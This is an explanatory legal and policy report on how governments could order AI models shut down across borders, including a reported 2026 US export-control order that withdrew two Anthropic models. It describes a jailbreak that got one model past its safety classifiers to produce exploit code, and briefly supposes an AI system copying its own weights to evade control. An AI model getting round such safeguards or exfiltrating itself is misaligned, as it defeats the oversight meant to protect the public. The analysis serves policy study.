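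*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes two recent American examples. In one, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and reports said that he then lost his Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later withdrew that statement, after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. The sanction bound Microsoft, and the court, though outside the United States, came under pressure because it relied on Microsoft's service.

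The other example is MBaer, a Swiss bank. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for it, which would have cut it off from dollar payments. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. The Swiss order had already put the bank in serious trouble, so the American proposal wasn't the only cause.

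However, this kind of pressure only penalizes whoever controls the machine for refusing, and the machine keeps running until they give in. A company that depends on foreign customers and American suppliers may give in within hours. A criminal group won't, and a state-backed laboratory that already expects sanctions has little more to lose by refusing.

### How American courts read a silent statute

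An American official's power to give orders abroad also depends on what Congress has written. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only at home, because applying American law to conduct in other countries causes friction with them and because Congress usually has domestic problems in mind. Three Supreme Court cases about shares, cigarettes and remote controls determine how a court would apply this presumption to an AI emergency order.

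In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison et al. v. National Australia Bank* (2010), foreign investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares on a foreign exchange alleged fraud based on deceptive conduct in Florida. The Court held that a statute doesn't apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does, and found nothing in the fraud provision about purchases abroad. The investors lost because the Court decided that the Florida conduct didn't make the case domestic. The provision's "focus" was the purchase or sale of shares, which had happened in Australia.

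The U.S. Supreme Court's *RJR Nabisco, Inc., et al. v. European Community et al* (2016) turned this reasoning into a two-step test:

1. The court looks for a clear, affirmative indication that the provision applies abroad. If there is one, the provision reaches as far as Congress set, and the test ends there.
2. If there is none, the court identifies the provision's focus and checks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If it did, the provision applies even if other conduct took place abroad.

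The European Community and 26 of its member states had sued the tobacco company under RICO, the American law against organised crime, accusing it of helping to launder drug money through cigarette sales. RICO has no express statement that it applies abroad, but some of the offences it incorporates do. The Court considered that enough to apply RICO's criminal prohibitions abroad. It applied the test separately to the section that lets victims sue for damages and found no such indication there, so it rejected the claims because the injuries were in Europe. A statute's reach abroad can therefore differ from one section to another.

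The U.S. Supreme Court made the second step harder to pass in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from six foreign parties that used its trademarks around the world, and the trial court had barred them from using the marks anywhere. A majority of five justices held that trademark law applies only if the infringing use itself takes place in the United States, so domestic harm alone is no longer enough. The other four would have applied the law to foreign sales likely to confuse American consumers.

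Suppose A is the United States and the AI Kill Switch Act has become law. The bill has a clause on investigations abroad, but under *RJR Nabisco* that does not automatically extend its clause on orders abroad, so an order would probably fail the first step.

At the second step, the outcome depends largely on which conduct a court considers relevant. The bill requires a company to carry out an order and fines it for failing to, so a court could treat what the company's staff do or refuse to do as the relevant conduct. In that case, if Tarn's engineers in the United States can shut down the servers in B, an order to them is a domestic use of the statute. If the court focused on the running of the model instead, the conduct would be in B and Tarn would win. The first reading seems better, because the majority in *Abitron* looked to the specific action on which Congress had based liability.

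Suppose instead that a subsidiary in B controls the servers and its staff there ignore the order. Both the refusal and the running model are in B. Even if the model is attacking hospitals in Ohio, the harm alone doesn't make the case domestic. International law would let the United States make a rule based on those effects, but Congress would not have made one. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) criticises *Abitron* for this kind of result, arguing that requiring domestic conduct may exclude cases Congress meant to cover when it mainly wanted to prevent harmful effects.

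The FRONTIER Act would have only a slightly stronger claim to apply abroad, despite its references to "interstate or foreign commerce". In *Abitron*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a statute doesn't apply abroad merely because its definition of commerce includes foreign commerce. The government could cite other parts of the bill, such as the rule that an order binds affiliates, but none expressly mentions conduct abroad.

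*RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* calls the instruction to find a statute's focus "rather mushy" because it lets judges decide which domestic contacts count. As a result, neither the official who signs an emergency order nor the company that receives it can be sure how far it reaches.

Congress can avoid the problem by naming the foreign conduct. A bill that Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) would prohibit "United States persons from advancing artificial intelligence capabilities within the People's Republic of China". A court would have no trouble at the first step, because the bill prohibits activity in China. The bill would apply only to United States persons, so it would cover an American engineer in Shanghai but not her Chinese colleagues.

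An emergency statute could similarly provide that an order applies "wherever the machines running the model are". The government then wouldn't need to argue about the statute's focus. It would still need an accepted ground in international law if it wanted other countries to respect the order, and someone it could compel to carry it out.

### The emails in Dublin

The closest precedent for such an order is a dispute over a Microsoft customer's emails. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for them as part of a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. The statute behind the warrant, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, did not mention data stored abroad.

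The government argued that the warrant involved no act in Ireland that required anyone's permission, because no American officer would go there and a Microsoft employee could retrieve the emails from the United States. Microsoft replied that the warrant still extended into Ireland, and that the two countries had a treaty for such requests.

In July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft. Following *Morrison*, it found that the statute did not address foreign data and that its focus was the privacy of stored communications. The invasion of privacy would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft accessed the emails. *Private Litigation as a Foreign Relations Problem* (2016) notes that the court used the presumption to limit purely public enforcement authority. The ruling is therefore a better guide to emergency orders than the private lawsuits in which courts often apply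 the presumption.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the justices decided it, and the Court dismissed the case as moot in April. The Act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. It also lets a provider challenge some demands that conflict with the law of a country that has an executive agreement with the United States.

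An emergency statute could borrow the idea of control by requiring a company to stop any model in its possession, custody or control, wherever the machines are. Tarn would have to stop its servers in B, but the rule wouldn't cover the university's copy, which Tarn doesn't control. As with the emails, an employee in A would do the work and no official would cross the border.

But fetching an email leaves the original where it was, and people in Dublin may never notice. Stopping a model turns off a service in B that a hospital may be using. That gives B a much better argument that A has exercised power on B's territory through a private company. A company that has kept the weights can restart the model, whereas nobody can take back an email that the police have read. However, the hospital may be harmed before the restart.

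Microsoft withheld the emails for more than four years during litigation. An emergency order can't wait that long, so both House bills let an order take effect before ordinary judicial review. If a court later finds the order unlawful, people in other countries will already have lost the service.

A company also has different ways to protect its customers from demands for data and from shutdown orders. Chavez explains that a provider without the encryption key can hand over only scrambled files. Encryption doesn't prevent a shutdown, because someone who can't read the data may still be able to switch off the machine. Protection against a shutdown depends on who holds the operating controls. Amazon has residents of the European Union run its European Sovereign Cloud, and Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft has to stop service.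 Chavez believes such arrangements can slow a cutoff but not prevent one.

The CLOUD Act does not authorize the American government to stop a model. The government has relied on sanctions and export controls to cut off access.

### Rules that follow the item

The grounds discussed so far concern people, places and effects. Through its export controls, the United States also claims authority over goods because of where and how they were made. If a company in California sells an etching machine to a chip factory in Taiwan, the United States can attach conditions to the export. If the factory later sells the machine to a buyer in a third country, American rules still apply to this re-export, because they cover American-made goods wherever those goods are. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts, usually 25 per cent by value.

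The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American equipment. For example, a factory in Taiwan might use a Californian machine to make a chip for a foreign designer. Even if the chip contains no American parts, the factory may need a licence from the US Department of Commerce before shipping it to a company in China, depending on the chip and the buyer.

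The rule dates from 1959, but it became much more important in 2020, when the department used it against the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped supplying it that September. The United States could enforce the rule from its own territory by cutting off the American machines, spare parts and software that TSMC needed to keep working.

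These controls have a stronger basis in American law than orders under an emergency statute that does not mention conduct abroad, because Congress expressly mentioned re-exports and transactions by foreign persons in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. However, the Act limits the power to items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and does not specify when a chip made entirely abroad is such an item.

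Other states have long rejected the claim that a state's jurisdiction follows its goods and technology abroad. In 1982, during a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community told Washington that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no known rule of international law gives a state jurisdiction over people abroad because of the goods or technology they hold. On this view, American law applies to the American company that made the etching machine but not to the factory that bought it, which is subject to Taiwan's law.

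The American reply is that the factory chose American equipment knowing the conditions attached, that the controls protect the United States from weapons and surveillance the chips could make possible, and that no country has to supply machines to a factory that arms its rivals. The last point is a strong reason to refuse to sell the next machine, but a weaker reason to fine the factory for chips it has already shipped. The argument that the factory consented is also weak if nobody else makes a comparable machine.

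Even so, the practice has spread. In October 2025 China announced its own licence requirement for certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or related technology, then suspended it a month later as part of a trade truce. If more large states claim jurisdiction on this basis, each will find it harder to call such a claim unlawful when another state makes it.

The United States has tried to extend this reasoning to AI models. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. It would also have covered some weights that companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American controls. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

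Export controls can work quickly. Chavez notes that existing rules let the government revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice." A foreign service that depends on American software updates, or on servers in the United States, may be affected immediately. But a licence governs the transfer of an item, so a chip already installed in B can keep running a model after the next shipment is cancelled.

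## How one national order stopped a hosted model worldwide

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used its export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models from users in every country. The department only had to send a letter to the company in San Francisco, and needed no foreign government's consent or officials abroad. Anthropic complied within hours, although the letter relied on a doubtful reading of the law.

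### From the letter to the restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it for defensive cybersecurity. Some accounts confuse it with Mythos Preview, an earlier version that went to a similar group in April.

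A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show new models to the government before release but expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government, which approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

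Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and the order followed about a day later, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). On Friday 12 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull the model.

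The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement would last until he revised or withdrew it.

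The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The letter therefore covered a bank in Frankfurt, a Canadian student in Boston on a visa, and many of Anthropic's own engineers. Americans could still use both models under the letter, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

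The department required Anthropic to cut off users in Germany, and Anthropic also cut off users in Ohio because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Lutnick may have wanted both results. According to a reporter's post on Backlist, Amodei told him that the ban meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." This second-hand account of a private conversation is weak evidence of his intent. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That data might let it keep Americans connected under a similar order, but foreigners would still lose access.

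Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes the terms, which exempted the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the more dangerous model came back first. That makes sense if the government trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted Fable 5's filters.

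On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and he set no remaining conditions in his statement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Some accounts wrongly date its return to 30 June, the day the legal restriction ended.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government gave two reasons, which are not entirely consistent. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. In public, officials and their allies talked mostly about the jailbreak, the technique for getting Fable 5 past its safeguards. But the letter did not restrict Americans, even though an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a Russian officer.

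David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

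Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It added that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

After two weeks of testing, Anthropic published a more detailed defence. Amazon's researchers had used the technique to find several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code.

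If that is right, an attacker lost very little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so others with access to the same report could repeat the comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The government has published no tests of its own.

The comparison covers only one bypass, however, and officials also had reason to worry about later ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that defeated Fable 5's safeguards generally would give the public something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Nobody had found such a jailbreak, but Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. This risk is a serious argument for strong safeguards and fast repairs. It is less convincing as a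 reason to withdraw the model on that particular Friday, because the same risk existed when the government helped test Fable 5 before its release.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when members pressed him on who had done the evaluation. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the centre changed its view or the decision rested on something else.

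The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. Rasser argues that the government should have had graded remedies, so that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and closer monitoring while the model stayed online. Sacks says the government did ask for a patch first. The public record doesn't show how much time or evidence Anthropic had when it supposedly refused.

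### A licence requirement by private letter

Export controls normally work through published rules, which a company checks to see whether its product, destination and customer require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that Kessler heads, can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public comment period.

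The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The breadth of the June letter was new, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It restricted two products that had needed no licence the day before, and it covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence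 end user" in certain countries, or serve a military-intelligence purpose there.

The second provision supports a ban on serving a Chinese military contractor much better than a ban on serving a hospital in Norway. The rule does cover diversion, where an item reaches a forbidden user through somebody else, and the government could argue that spies rarely sign up under their own names and that someone in Moscow can use an account opened in Oslo. That risk is a reason for Anthropic to check its customers more carefully, but it hardly explains a licence requirement for every foreign person regardless of country.

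The first provision has no such link to particular countries, but it raises a procedural question. On 18 June four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that, in their view, the Act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces their letter. Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

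Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required, because the bureau handles these letters differently from licence applications. This explains the bureau's usual practice but doesn't answer the members' question, which was whether the Act requires more when the department claims power over a new kind of technology.

Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers, so the department also needed the deemed export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, this counts as exporting the design to Brazil.

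### Is using a hosted model an export?

A Fable 5 user types a question and receives an answer. The user never sees the weights or the code, and the model stays on its servers. The letter could lawfully cover ordinary users only if this exchange counts as sending the model abroad or as releasing its technology to a foreigner in the United States.

The department's own past guidance suggests that remote use of a hosted model doesn't count as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau addressed how the rules apply to cloud computing, in which customers use software on somebody else's machines. Lawyers at Mayer Brown write on Mondaq that the department has consistently treated remote use of such software as neither an export nor a deemed export, as long as the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on the three opinions,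 which are still on the bureau's website.

A rule the bureau issued in 2016 supports the same conclusion. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the bureau said then that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The House seems to have read the law the same way, since in January 2026 it passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access.

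Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run and people can hardly read. The deemed export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. A company may therefore give a foreign employee in the United States a working program that it could not show him in source form. A user of a hosted model receives even less than that employee, because he doesn't get a copy of the program. This comparison helps only users inside the United States, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. For users abroad, the stronger argument is that the model was never sent.

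The government's best reply on this point is that a model's capabilities can be copied through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models by questioning them systematically. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving users access to the model begins to look like handing it over slowly.

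*Harvard Law Review* answers that a skilled engineer can also work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, and the regulations still don't treat object code as a release. This answer is good but incomplete, because distillation can be cheap and a rival laboratory can automate it. A more basic weakness of the distillation argument here is that it would justify limits on customers who send huge numbers of questions, but not on a student who asks Fable 5 to check an essay, since that doesn't extract the model. Distillation also has little to do with the jailbreak that prompted the order.

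Rozenshtein suggests treating some of the model's answers as the export instead. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a user in another country the missing piece of such a tool, the answer itself would cross the border, and it would not matter whether the model had moved. This theory works well for a dangerous answer but badly for a recipe or tax advice. To cover all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also named the models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

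The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. An engineer who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, so the deemed export rule fits her far better than it fits a customer. But as Rozenshtein points out, barring such staff could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. The government's broad reading of "release" would strengthen this defence. If letting people use a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days before the letter arrived. If it does not, Anthropic needs no exemption for its ordinary users. Both readings weaken the government's case on Fable 5, but not on Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

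Commentators disagree about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter became public, found the legal framework "facially plausible", while *Harvard Law Review* calls it novel and uncertain. The case for controlling access by people who handle the weights seems sound, and a narrower control on dangerous answers might survive in court. But a ban on all use by all foreigners probably went beyond what current rules allow.

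### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked the federal trial court in Washington to set the order aside, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, arguing that the loss of access was making its business less viable.

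Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch decides a matter of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February. Legion also relied on the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" from controls under the main statute on economic sanctions. Lutnick had not used that statute, so the amendment would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on the statute.

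The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's work under it from the general statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. So Legion would probably have had to show that the department had acted entirely outside its powers, which is harder than showing that it had explained its decision badly or skipped a required step.

Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court therefore never decided whether remote use of a model is an export, and the department gave up none of the authority it had claimed. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary review process.

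An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a court reviews it. A government could use the same power repeatedly, lifting each order once the company agrees to its terms.

### Why it took effect everywhere

The June order worked because three conditions held. First, Anthropic alone decided whether anyone could use the models. Some customers reached Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but they too depended on Anthropic's permission. All three cloud companies are American, so the department could have written to them if it had needed to.

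The second condition was that Anthropic and its suppliers controlled the servers holding the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that companies such as Anthropic typically keep the weights of their leading models in the United States while people around the world use them over the internet. Cutting off that access ended the service in Frankfurt and Tokyo as quickly as in Chicago. Even if some of the servers had been abroad, Anthropic's staff could have shut down the service from California, as Tarn's engineers could in the earlier data centre example.

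Third, the letter went to a company that could face severe penalties under American law. Anthropic had its headquarters and executives in the United States, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was valued at more than $900 billion. It publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A company in that position will rarely risk prosecution to find out whether an order is valid, so users lost access despite the legal doubts. The order therefore reached further in practice than its legal basis probably justified.

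Because of these facts, the dispute also did not raise the hardest questions about acting across borders. The department ordered an American company to act within the United States, which a state may do under almost any view of international law. An American court would have had little reason to apply the presumption against extraterritoriality, because the order regulated largely domestic conduct.

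Each condition could easily have been different. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people in dozens of countries could have had copies by the time the letter arrived three days later, and Anthropic could not have shut those copies down.

Or suppose Anthropic had licensed the weights to an independent German company, which ran the model for European customers in its own Frankfurt data centre. The letter also covered transfers between foreign countries and within a single one, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The department could have objected if anyone moved the weights again, but running the model where it already was would not have been a transfer. Anthropic could have ended the contract and withheld updates, but if it had no remote control over the machines, only the German company's staff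 could have switched the model off.

Kimi K2.7 is a real example of the last case, a model with a foreign developer. It is made by Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit code. If the department considered that ability dangerous enough to withdraw Fable 5, it had the same reason to withdraw Kimi. The department could try to cut Moonshot off from American chips and customers, but it could not compel the company to stop running the model in China.

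## Copies of the weights

Every user lost access to Fable 5 in June because they all depended on machines that Anthropic controlled. Someone who holds a copy of the weights can keep running the model whatever the developer does. To stop that use, a government has to find and be able to compel either the holder or someone who supplies the holder with machines.

### How big a copy is

Suppose Tarn's model has a trillion weights and stores each one as an 8-bit number, which takes up one byte. The file is then about 1 terabyte, small enough to fit on a pocket-sized portable drive.

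A 10-gigabit network link, which is ordinary in a data centre, carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it can transfer a terabyte in a little over 13 minutes. In the 90 minutes that the government reportedly gave Anthropic in June, such a link could carry six complete copies of Tarn's model. A home connection of 100 megabits a second would need about 22 hours to send one copy.

To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of AI chips. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes, so the model fits on one server with 128 gigabytes to spare. Some of that spare memory is needed to store data for each conversation. If Tarn stored each weight in 16 bits, the file would double and need two such servers. At 4 bits it would fit on four chips, usually with some loss of quality.

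These are best cases, because slow disks and busy networks lengthen the transfer, and a careful developer limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. One server can't run a popular service. If each server handles 100 conversations at once (an illustrative number), a million simultaneous users need 10,000 servers with 80,000 chips. Controls on chips can hold back an operator of that size, but they do little against a dozen people sharing one server. Those people also get the model without the classifiers that monitor a hosted service like Fable 5, because the classifiers are separate systems.

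### Weights that anyone can download

If Tarn has published its weights, the government of A can order it to take down the download page, stop releasing new versions and end technical support. The government could next address an order to the repository, the site that stores the files for others to download. Hugging Face and GitHub are American companies, so the United States could compel them if a statute gave it the power.

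It is doubtful that either of the two House bills would give it that power. The AI Kill Switch Act is written for companies that earn large sums from a model they offer, which doesn't describe a file-sharing site. The FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the developer. A repository that keeps Tarn's own page online at Tarn's request might qualify. But if Tarn obeys the order and a stranger later uploads the same file, the repository is not acting in concert with Tarn by leaving that copy up.

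American courts have ordered the removal of software before. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a short program that decrypted film DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley, who had posted it on his magazine's website, and the courts ordered him to remove the program and his links to other sites that offered it. By the time he lost his appeal in 2001, people had copied the program to sites around the world and printed its code on T-shirts. A model with a trillion weights is a much larger file, which limits casual sharing, but a single saved copy is enough to start the sharing again.

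A repository can find exact copies automatically by computing a short code called a hash from each uploaded file and comparing it with the hash of the banned file. If someone changes even one of the trillion weights, the hash no longer matches. Staff can look for altered versions by name or by testing them, but this is slow on a site with very many models. People can also use a repository in another country, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China, or a peer-to-peer network, where users send pieces of the file directly to one another and there is no central site that could be ordered to remove it.

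The repository may also have records of who downloaded the file. If the government can obtain these records lawfully, they could be more useful than the takedown, because they would identify some of the holders inside A, whom the government can compel. They would not help with the university in B, or with anyone who got the file from a friend.

### Copies held by partners and cloud hosts

A developer that licenses its weights to a few partners knows who has them. Tarn can list every cloud company and university with a copy. A can order Tarn to end those licences, demand that the partners delete their copies, and withhold updates. A can also order partners in its territory directly if the statute covers them.

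To stop a partner in B from running the model, Tarn relies mainly on their contract. Long before any emergency, Tarn can include a clause requiring the partner to suspend the model within an hour of a notice. If the partner refuses, Tarn can sue it in B's courts, which might enforce the clause as an ordinary commercial promise. They might also refuse to enforce it if they see the lawsuit as a way to carry out a foreign government's order on B's territory. Either way, the lawsuit will probably take much longer than the emergency.

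Tarn can also keep technical control by giving partners encrypted weights that run only while Tarn supplies a key. It could then stop a partner's copy within minutes, much like a hosted model. However, some partners want their own copy so that a foreign government can't switch it off. Microsoft's promise to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners serves that purpose, but a key held in the United States would defeat that purpose.

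Deletion is hard to verify. An inspector can watch a partner wipe a disk but can't show that nobody made another copy in the previous year. Licensed copies can also become public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them on a peer-to-peer network. Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights continued to circulate.

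### Leaked and stolen copies

An order to a thief is unlikely to work, because the government may not know who or where the thief is. An order to Tarn helps only indirectly, by making the company preserve evidence and describe the stolen model so that others can recognise it. The government can then approach the companies that might be renting machines to the thief. A cloud company in A can close the thief's account, but one in B will have to do so only if B's authorities agree. If a foreign government has the copy, no cloud company or police force is likely to recover it.

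A thief who steals model weights to gain an edge over others has a reason to keep them secret, so only one or two copies may exist for a while. A government that acts quickly can still contain the theft, whereas it may be too late to contain published weights an hour after their release.

An AI system might also copy its own weights to another machine without permission. There may then be no human to threaten with prison, so it would be more useful to direct an order at whoever owns the machine or account the system is using. Such copying could trigger an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, but that order would go to the company that offers the model, which may no longer control the machine running the copy.

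### Models built from other models

Other developers train published weights further, compress them or merge them with other models, and each result is a new file with a new owner. Developers have made more than 200,000 such derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*. Some are national projects. National Law Review reports that the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen and that Singapore moved its main SEA-LION model to a Qwen base.

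If China ordered Alibaba to withdraw Qwen, Alibaba could stop publishing it, but the derivatives K2 Think and SEA-LION would keep running under the laws of the Emirates and Singapore, respectively. Those two governments would have to decide whether to stop them. A derivative's developers may also have improved it so much that they reasonably regard it as their own.

The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions, but someone would still have to determine which models those are. A fine-tuned copy usually has weights close to the original's, so an investigator with both files can compare them. A distilled model is trained only on the original's answers and may share no weights with it, so proving the connection requires other evidence, such as account records or suspicious similarities in the answers. A government short of time would do better to look for the few derivatives that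 have both the dangerous ability and many users than to pursue all 200,000.

### The American export entry for weights

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule was meant to control exports of model weights before copies left the country. It added entry 4E091 to the export-control list. BIS (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, limited the entry to "certain advanced closed-weight" models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains the conditions.

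The entry applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, and the bureau would normally refuse one outside a short list of allies. There were three exemptions:

- weights that the developer had published;
- closed models built on published ones, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher;
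- closed models trained with less computing than the most powerful published model.

The last exemption raised the threshold whenever someone released a larger open model. If the largest open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt from the entry, although that is twice the basic threshold. This makes some sense, because a licence requirement achieves little if foreigners can already download something better. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. A smaller closed model specially trained in virology could be more dangerous than a larger, general open model.

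The licence requirement exempted published weights, which are the hardest copies to stop. A company needed a licence to send its weights to one trusted customer in Brazil, but not to put the same weights on a public website. The exemption comes from the wider export regulations, which have long excluded most published technology and software because there is little point in licensing a file's export to one person once everyone has it.

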